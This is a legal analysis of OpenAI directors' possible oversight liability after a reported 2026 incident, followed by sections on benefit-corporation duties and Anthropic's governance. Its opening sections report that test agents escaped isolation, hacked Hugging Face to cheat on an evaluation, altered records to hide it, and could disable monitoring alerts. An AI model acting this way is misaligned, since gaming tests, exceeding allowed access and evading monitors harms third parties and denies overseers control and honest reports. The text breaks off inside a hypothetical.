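In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the facts known so far, OpenAI's directors would probably defeat an oversight claim over the attack. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, and although some staff saw warning signs as early as May, there is no public evidence that the directors were told about them. The directors would face a greater risk of liability if a similar attack happened again, because they now know that one is possible.

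### How the attack happened

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI gave its agents a set of hacking problems to test how capable they were. It intended most of them to work alone and without internet access, but they left one another messages on an internal system, reached the internet and attacked outside companies to try to cheat on the test.

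OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and some 700 of these joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's network.

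Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26. The June 27 date comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which took it from the company's longer technical report, and the July 7 date comes from CyberScoop.

| Date | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
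| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and the security team begins to repair it |
| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| July 19–20 | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
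| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 repair did not know about the message board. It admits that it was weak at passing early warnings upward, and that some of those warnings "should have triggered an earlier response". It also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

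The company's critics draw harsher conclusions from much the same dates. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It stresses the June 27 decision and how quickly testing resumed, and quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The campaign is not neutral, since Tyler Whitmer, who helped write it, also represents nonprofits that are suing OpenAI, but the most damaging dates came from OpenAI itself.

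California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper supervision. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's published account attributes the discovery to an alert from its own monitoring, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The published account would be better for the directors in an oversight case, because it suggests that the company had a monitoring system that worked, although late.

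### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100" in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. California lets plaintiffs use "Does" as placeholders for defendants they may identify later. The state has not named any director, but it could try to add one if it found evidence that the director personally took part in the alleged wrongs.

The state relies on two legal theories:

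- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure and closely monitored testing but ignored its own policies.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer or network connected to the internet.

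According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. These counts do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by providing little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

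California is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, restitution, any profits OpenAI made from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have also counted each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of surgical mesh.

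OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

States can sue a company's leaders personally. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant in June 2026 when it sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to the public. The suit concerns a product OpenAI sold, and its claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Altman sits on OpenAI's boards, but Florida's claims do not depend on his fiduciary duties as a director.

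Four nonprofits have also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI businesses over incidents of this kind. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks an injunction and names only companies and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants.

### The investigations

Delaware's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, an order to hand over information (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). This matters especially for the directors because Delaware's attorney general can enforce the duties of people who run Delaware charities, such as the OpenAI Foundation. The attorney general's office had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, on conditions that included safety oversight by the Foundation.

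The Alabama Attorney General (2026) was the first to act, announcing a subpoena on August 24 and accusing OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include its officers and board members. This widens the search for documents but is not an accusation against any director. However, if board papers become public through one of these cases, shareholders could use them.

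Two federal inquiries are under way:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14. It wants records of security incidents and marketing materials, and plans to make top AI executives testify, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.
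- Members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Altman in September asking for answers about the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

Neither inquiry has produced a finding against a director.

### Which laws might OpenAI have broken?

An oversight claim usually needs a broken law, and four sets of laws could be relevant to the attack:

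| Law | Main duty | In force | Maximum penalty | Are directors personally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | No |
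| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| Federal and Californian computer-intrusion laws | Do not knowingly enter a computer without permission | Since the 1980s | Prison, fines and damages | Yes, if they knowingly took part |

The first three laws penalise only the company, but a breach that directors knowingly allowed could still support an oversight claim against them.

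California's law SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered developers must usually report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which happened at Hugging Face. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes the exception, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

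According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions to hide their cheating. But this deception was mainly aimed at the software that scored the test, and SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. California could reply that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not a cover-up. The state would also have to show that the behaviour increased the risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

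The state might do better by arguing that OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework meant to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain says that this document largely covers models OpenAI releases, while an older one, the Preparedness Framework, also covers models it uses internally. The model that led the attack was for internal research only, so testing it without adequate monitoring may have broken the older policy but not the framework OpenAI adopted to comply with the law. But SB 53 requires a framework to address the risk that models used internally will evade oversight, and if OpenAI's failed to do so, the framework itself could be a violation.

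New York's RAISE Act does not apply to the July attack because it takes effect in January 2027. After that, OpenAI's directors will have another set of legal duties to ask about when they receive reports on testing.

**The EU AI Act.** OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which developers can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days. They should also make a board committee or similar body responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and give the people managing that risk enough resources. This is the closest that any of the four comes to setting out how a board should organise itself. But the Act covers models on the European market, so OpenAI could argue that it did not apply to the internal model, though the company has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played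 a smaller part in the attack.

**Computer-intrusion law.** A person who did to Hugging Face what the agents did would probably have committed a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 502 of California's Penal Code. Both laws also let victims sue for damages. But they require that someone intentionally or knowingly entered a computer, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. It is unsettled whether an agent's aims can count as its developer's intention. The argument for liability would be stronger if staff knew that agents were breaking into other people's computers and let them continue. A director would be at risk only if they knew this too.

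The case against the directors could also rest on a breach of ordinary consumer law. If they knew that OpenAI was making false public claims about the security of its testing, they were knowingly allowing deception, regardless of what SB 53 requires.

Congress could remove some of these duties by passing a law that pre-empts, or overrides, state AI laws. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to do this through that year's defence bill, and Congress left it out. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the self-regulatory safety framework he later laid out for AI companies. Neither the order nor the framework can repeal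 a state law, so state laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Even a federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act might leave in place the general consumer and nuisance law that California's suit relies on.

### Would an oversight claim succeed?

OpenAI had a board-level reporting system, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so shareholders could not easily claim that the directors made no effort to set one up. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays to model releases and caused others by asking for more information.

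However, this testimony concerns the release of models, and OpenAI never meant to release the one that led the attack. The restructuring agreements give the committee oversight of safety practices in both development and deployment, so its members should have been asking about internal tests too. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. A shareholder might compare the committee to Boeing's board before the first 737 MAX crash, though that board had no safety committee.

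The committee also belongs to the Foundation, but a suit over OpenAI Group's losses would target the Group's directors. They would have to explain how they learned what the committee knew. Most of them sit on the Foundation's board too, which would make that explanation easier.

OpenAI says that even the leaders of the July repair did not know what another team had seen in May. If so, the directors probably did not know either, and a red-flag claim over the July attack would fail.

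Shareholders could also use the same fact to argue that OpenAI's reporting system was inadequate. Blue Bell's directors lost their motion to dismiss partly because managers could choose whether to tell them about food safety. OpenAI's system had a similar gap if no rule required staff to report an agent's escape to senior leaders. But Blue Bell sold food under detailed safety regulations, and no court has yet held that an AI company's control of its models is mission-critical in the same way.

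**Bad faith.** According to the Stanford article, which argues that boards are already exposed to liability over AI that improves itself, the best evidence of bad faith would be a specific warning. Directors would be at serious risk if they were warned that a design decision would make a system impossible to monitor and went ahead without adequate controls. OpenAI's decision not to run its monitoring software on the hacking tests could qualify if the directors knew about it and understood the danger. If researchers made the decision on their own, it looks more like carelessness by staff.

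OpenAI's public assurances could also count against its directors, as a director's public statements did in the 737 MAX case. California alleges that the company repeatedly told the public it monitored its models robustly. A shareholder would need to connect those assurances to particular directors.

**Illegality.** This element is uncertain for the reasons above. OpenAI's directors could cite the SolarWinds decision, where shareholders did not identify a law the company had broken. But SolarWinds was the victim of hackers, while OpenAI's own agents carried out this attack.

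**Damage to the company.** OpenAI has acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It paused some training and delayed a new model, Astra. It must also pay lawyers and may have to pay penalties. A shareholder could claim these losses only if better oversight would have prevented them. If the directors ignored a clear warning in June, that could have caused all of the losses. If OpenAI filed a report to California late, that would have caused only a fine, because the attack was already over.

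**Who could sue.** OpenAI Group had private investors but no publicly traded shares when the attack happened in July. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had filed confidentially for a share offering in June. Delaware law requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong, so the suit would have to come from Microsoft, another investor or an employee who held shares then, not from someone who buys in a later offering. Large investors may not want to damage a company whose value they hope will rise. The plaintiff would usually also have to persuade a judge that at least half the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its own losses, but it could not enforce the directors' duties to the company.

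Several unknown facts could change this assessment:

| Unknown fact | Answer that would help shareholders | Answer that would help the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Did any director hear about the warnings of May and June before the attack? | Yes, and the minutes record no response | No, or they asked for action and received credible assurances |
| Did the Safety and Security Committee receive regular reports on internal tests? | No, it reviewed only releases | Yes, and it asked questions about them |
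| Who decided to run the tests without monitoring software? | Directors approved it despite a warning | Research staff decided it themselves |
| When did the 80 or more losses of control happen, and who knew? | Many came before July, and directors knew | Most came later, or were minor |
| Did SB 53 require a report, and did OpenAI make it? | It did, and directors knew that nobody had made one | It did not, or OpenAI reported on time |

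### The dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

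The dismissals came too late to affect what directors knew in July, but they matter for later oversight because directors depend on employees to report problems. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, and the directors know it, the directors cannot safely treat a lack of complaints as evidence that there are no problems. By OpenAI's account, it enforced a legitimate rule, and a company that tests dangerous models does have good reasons to protect information about them. No court has ruled on which account is correct.

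SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain safety employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a supervisor and to colleagues with authority to investigate. METR is not a government body, so a message to it might not qualify, although the researchers may have raised the same concerns internally. The law also requires the largest developers to offer these employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

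This lets warnings reach the board without going through the chief executive, but it can be slow. If an employee had reported the agents' escape in late May, the directors might not have heard of it until August, a month after the attack. A board could ask to receive serious reports immediately. OpenAI's directors could also have an outside lawyer investigate the dismissals and report to them directly. That would give them a good answer to a shareholder who later accused them of not wanting to know.

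### What if it happens again?

The July attack is a red flag for any later incidents. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review, so directors on that committee cannot claim they were unaware of the danger after that date. More warnings have followed. California's complaint describes similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

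OpenAI's response so far would help its directors. The company halted some training, isolated its tests more strictly and began to require monitoring for its most capable models. When staff receive the most severe kind of alert, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Similar efforts helped Boeing's directors defeat the suit over the door plug.

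Shareholders would look for evidence that OpenAI's safety efforts had weakened. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, states that the company dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its work to other groups. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after it published its findings. The first decision could be reasonable if the directors asked who would take over the team's work, and the second if they asked whether the new safeguards had passed their tests. If agents attack another company and the minutes show that nobody asked these questions, shareholders could argue that the attack on Hugging Face had already warned the directors, as Boeing's shareholders argued about the first crash after the second.

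## Must directors put public safety ahead of profit?

Delaware law does not generally require directors to put public safety ahead of profit. They must obey safety laws even when breaking them would be profitable, but many dangerous AI releases are lawful, and directors' duties in those cases depend on the company's charter. At an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet or Meta, directors may give up profit for safety only if they believe that shareholders will gain in the long run. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects, and may favour either. OpenAI Group's charter forbids its directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety or security questions.

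### Ordinary corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to "maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term" for its shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) traces this wording to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a decision about Meta. Directors may help employees, customers or the public, but only as a means of increasing that value.

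Directors have wide discretion to put safety ahead of immediate profit when they do so for the company's long-run value. Alphabet's board could delay a model because an accident would bring lawsuits, drive away business customers or cause its best researchers to resign. A judge applying the business judgment rule would not check whether these losses outweighed the sales lost to the delay.

The directors in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) lost because they did not offer a reason of this kind. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, charged for very few ads. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the shares and ran it largely as a community service. eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that made it very costly for eBay to buy more shares and hard for it to sell its stake to a single buyer.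 They said they wanted to protect the site's culture from eBay after their deaths.

Chancellor Chandler cancelled the plan. He held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use such a defence to protect a strategy that openly rejects making money for shareholders. But he did not order Craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and eBay had not asked him to. If the directors had said the free listings were good for business, the business judgment rule would probably have protected them.

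The decision gives directors a reason to describe safety spending in commercial terms, even when their real motive is concern for the public. In the Disney case, the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors act in bad faith when, for example, they act for a purpose other than the company's interests. A director who writes that a delay "will cost our shareholders billions, but it is right" is therefore creating evidence of disloyalty, which an exculpation clause does not cover. Shareholders could rarely prove such a motive, because few directors would put it in writing.

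Directors have less freedom when they sell control of the company. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), they must seek the best price reasonably available. If Alphabet's board were selling the company for cash, for example, it could not choose a much lower bid on the grounds that the bidder had a better safety record.

*McRitchie* itself concerned harm to other companies. James McRitchie, who owned shares in many of them, wanted Meta's directors to run the company for the benefit of shareholders' whole portfolios. Vice Chancellor Laster held that the directors' duties concern only shareholders' investment in Meta.

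The rule McRitchie wanted would have been hard to apply. A pension fund with shares in 5,000 companies might want Meta to hold back a risky product, while Mark Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in Meta, might want to release it. The rule also might not have protected the public well. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that diversified investors are a weak substitute for regulators on climate change, partly because much of the damage falls on poor countries where these investors own little. An AI disaster could also do most of its harm to people and public services outside any portfolio.

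### Public benefit corporations

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. This must be a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people or interests other than the shareholders as such. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance this benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of those "materially affected" by the company's conduct.

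If criminals use a model to help them attack a hospital, the hospital is materially affected, even if it has never bought anything from the developer. Anthropic's board must take it into account. But the statute does not rank or weight the three interests, so a board can consider the hospital carefully and still decide in the shareholders' favor.

Section 365(b) protects the directors who made that choice. The law treats them as having fulfilled their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was "both informed and disinterested" and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Under the same subsection, the hospital has no right to sue them for balancing competing interests badly.

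Section 365(c) protects directors in two more ways. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest do not act in bad faith or disloyally merely by failing to balance the required interests, so an exculpation clause can free them from damages. Owning the company's shares is also not a conflict by itself. According to Lichtenberg, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 price of the November 2026 offering. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave about $4 billion. Large holdings align directors with shareholders, whom directors of an ordinary corporation are supposed to serve, but shareholders' interests are only one of the three that Anthropic's directors are supposed to balance.

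#### How much stock does it take to sue?

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of stock is enough when that is less than 2%.

For Anthropic, the $2 million limit is far lower:

- $2 million ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares.
- The company has roughly 17 billion shares, so 2% would be about 340 million, worth around $28 billion.

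Shareholders can combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have just enough at the offer price. Fewer people would be needed if the share price rose. In a derivative suit, they must also have owned shares when the board made the decision. Until OpenAI Group lists its shares, its investors need the full 2%, and only a few very large ones are likely to own that much.

A safety charity could therefore buy enough Anthropic stock to challenge a later decision, though $2 million is a lot for most charities. An investor who thinks the company spends too much on safety could do the same. The threshold applies only to suits over how directors balance profit against other interests, so someone who owns a single share can still bring an oversight claim if the directors ignored evidence of lawbreaking.

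Under section 366, the company must also tell shareholders at least every two years what objectives the board has set for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, how it measures progress, and how well it has done. The directors choose both the objectives and the measures.

#### The first court ruling

In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* (2026), the Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe when they sell control. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in new financing in return for an option to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at a low price. This would raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) reports that holders of more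 than half the stock objected and demanded a vote. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit on July 29, 2026. He held that *Revlon*'s duty to pursue only the best price cannot bind directors who must balance three interests. He then applied section 365(b). The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and not grossly negligent. In their complaint, they challenged only its search for better financing, not its knowledge of students or the company's mission.

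Cook suggested that shareholders might have to show that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Gibson Dunn does not treat this point as settled. Read literally, the requirement would protect a board that knew a model's expected revenue but had never looked at its safety tests, because the board was well informed about one interest. It would make more sense to find the decision uninformed if the directors had neglected any of the three.

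Cook also left open whether courts should examine such a sale more closely by asking if the directors' balancing was reasonable. The shareholders had conceded a great deal and had not asked for the company's records before suing. Shareholders who prepared better could get further in a case over an AI release, but they would still have to overcome the same statutory protection.

### OpenAI's mission-only clause

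OpenAI Group would ordinarily have to balance the same three interests. But according to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company's charter has a special rule for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On these issues, the board must consider "only the Mission", which is the same as the Foundation's, and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

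The memorandum calls the clause consistent with section 141(a) of the corporation statute, which gives the board power to manage the company except as the statute or charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore limit what directors do, and OpenAI's charter limits what they may consider.

An investor could argue that this goes too far. Section 365(a) requires the directors of every public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, while the clause requires OpenAI's directors to ignore them. Under section 361, the rules for public benefit corporations prevail over the general corporation statute where they differ, so section 141(a) may not be enough to make the clause valid. OpenAI could reply that section 365(a) is about managing the business as a whole, that its directors consider shareholders' returns when they set prices, borrow money and build data centres,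 and that investors bought their shares subject to the charter. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook did not have to consider a clause like this one. OpenAI's reply is reasonable, but it remains uncertain whether the clause is valid.

#### What is a safety issue?

The memorandum does not define a safety or security issue. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is clearly one, and the price of a ChatGPT subscription is not, but many decisions fall between them. Suppose the board has to divide $20 billion worth of computing power between training a new model and testing the current one. The directors could call this a budget decision and consider profit, or call it a safety decision and ignore profit. They would have to classify it themselves before they knew which rule applied. A cautious board would ask the Safety and Security Committee for its view.

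Even for an undisputed safety issue, "the Mission" and "safety" mean different things. A director might sincerely believe that an early release would cure diseases sooner, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of a less careful rival. Both are arguments about benefiting humanity. Under the clause, the director may not vote for a release to make shareholders richer but may treat money as a means to the mission, and a judge would find it hard to tell these motives apart.

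The clause may also not cover decisions that never reach the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. As the memorandum describes it, the clause binds the Group's board and the committee but does not mention officers. The committee can halt a release even when the model's risks fall within the company's own limits, but only if it decides to step in.

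#### Who could enforce it?

| Who | What they could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's investors | Sue for breach of the charter | They would be suing to make the company care less about their money |
| The OpenAI Foundation | Replace the Group's directors | Most of its own directors sit on the Group's board |
| California's attorney general | Take a dispute under the memorandum to court in San Francisco | The memorandum records that the clause exists but does not separately promise that directors will obey it |
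| A member of the public | Almost nothing | Directors owe them no duty |

An investor might avoid the 2% threshold by arguing that the suit enforces the clause, not the balancing requirement. Employees who own shares and worry about safety would be the most likely to try this. If they won, they could ask the court to order the board to reconsider its decision without regard to profit.

California could respond to the difficulty in the table by arguing that a promise to have a rule is worthless if the directors may ignore it. The attorneys general also have broader powers over the Foundation because it is a charity. Without the attorneys general, the strictest safety duty of any of these boards would depend largely on the directors' willingness to enforce it against themselves.

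### Who can override whom at Anthropic

Anthropic relies on control over who its directors are, and its charter has no rule like OpenAI's. According to its prospectus, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. In October 2026 the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

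The cover of the prospectus says that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker puts that majority at four of seven seats, but it looks less secure in the Associated Press's more detailed account. The Trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders, led by the co-founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most board seats. According to KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

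If the other six directors split evenly over whether to delay a model, the seventh would decide. The Trust and the founders' allies would have to agree on who fills that seat, so the Trust could nominate someone cautious, but the founders' allies could refuse to accept that person.

| Group | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects three directors and nominates a fourth | Has no authority over daily management or strategy |
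| The seven co-founders | Hold 50.1% of the general vote and so choose three directors | Cannot choose the Trust's three |
| Employees | Vote on a few specified matters through Class E shares | Have no general vote through those shares |
| Public shareholders | Share the other 49.9% of the general vote | Cannot outvote the founders while the founders agree |
| Board of directors | Manages the company and can dismiss its chief executive | Must balance the three interests |

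*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the Trust's trustees can advise the company but cannot order it to hold back a model. loops found that the charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning would give the trustees time to speak to the directors they had elected, or to replace them.

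In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He expects the Trust to become the dominant power once enough founders have left. Even if the Trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

#### What the prospectus tells shareholders

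The prospectus tells buyers on its cover that the board is required to balance their financial interests against two others. Directors may therefore accept lower returns to protect the public, and someone who bought shares in the offering can hardly claim to be surprised. The filing also describes the trustees as insulated from the company's financial performance, so that they can judge whether it is striking the balance properly. (If the company misdescribed its safety work, buyers might have a separate claim under securities law.)

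But a company that has the right to sacrifice profit may seldom use it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt most of its proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has a serious argument for this, since a developer that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. But the same argument applies to almost any precaution that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, so directors who accept it too readily would rarely sacrifice profit for safety.

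### Are mission guardians too strong or too weak?

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that investors' demands for quick returns are dangerous when the product itself is dangerous. The company says in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it added trustees who do not gain when the share price rises. Critics disagree about whether these people will have too much power or too little.

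Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, think that guardians can harm both investors and the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it independent directors who could override Unilever on social questions and choose their own successors. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

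The loss of value is weaker evidence than it looks, because shareholders were also unhappy about Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in January 2022. The reversal over the licence is stronger evidence, because it shows that guardians can lose control of the decision they care about most if the parent company can bypass them.

Fried sees a second example in OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all its employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The episode is good evidence that a board with full legal power can lose to employees whom the company cannot replace. But an independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had caused the dismissal, so the episode is poor evidence about what happens when a board stops a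 dangerous product.

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Tallarita similarly doubted that unusual charters could keep the profit motive out of a company that depends on investors' money and a few highly paid researchers. On this view, the problem is weak guardians. The Associated Press quotes Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, making a related point about Anthropic. If the Trust disagrees with the directors, it has to go to the trouble of removing them, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

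Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because, as he understood it in June 2026, a large majority of investors could end the Trust, and trustees who knew this would compromise before investors revolted. But he spoke before Anthropic published its prospectus. In October, loops examined the company's charter, which did not let shareholders remove the Trust's special share without the Trust's consent. Any power for investors to end the Trust therefore had to be in a trust agreement that Anthropic had not published. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, they hold the power that Fried wanted outside investors to have. That power might still restrain the trustees, but it would give buyers of the public shares little protection.

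On decisions about releasing a model, the critics who think the guardians are too weak have the stronger case against Anthropic, because the Trust cannot veto a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a decision to go to the board. Fried's worry fits OpenAI better, because the Foundation can replace the Group's whole board and its committee can stop a release. But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, points out that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". They may be less likely to stop a release than their powers suggest.

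### A hypothetical: delaying a model for six months

Suppose Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI Group each have an identical new model ready. Their safety teams find that it can help criminals attack hospitals, and that six more months of work would remove the danger. No law forbids a release now. Each board receives these invented estimates:

- A delay would cost the company $8 billion in profit.
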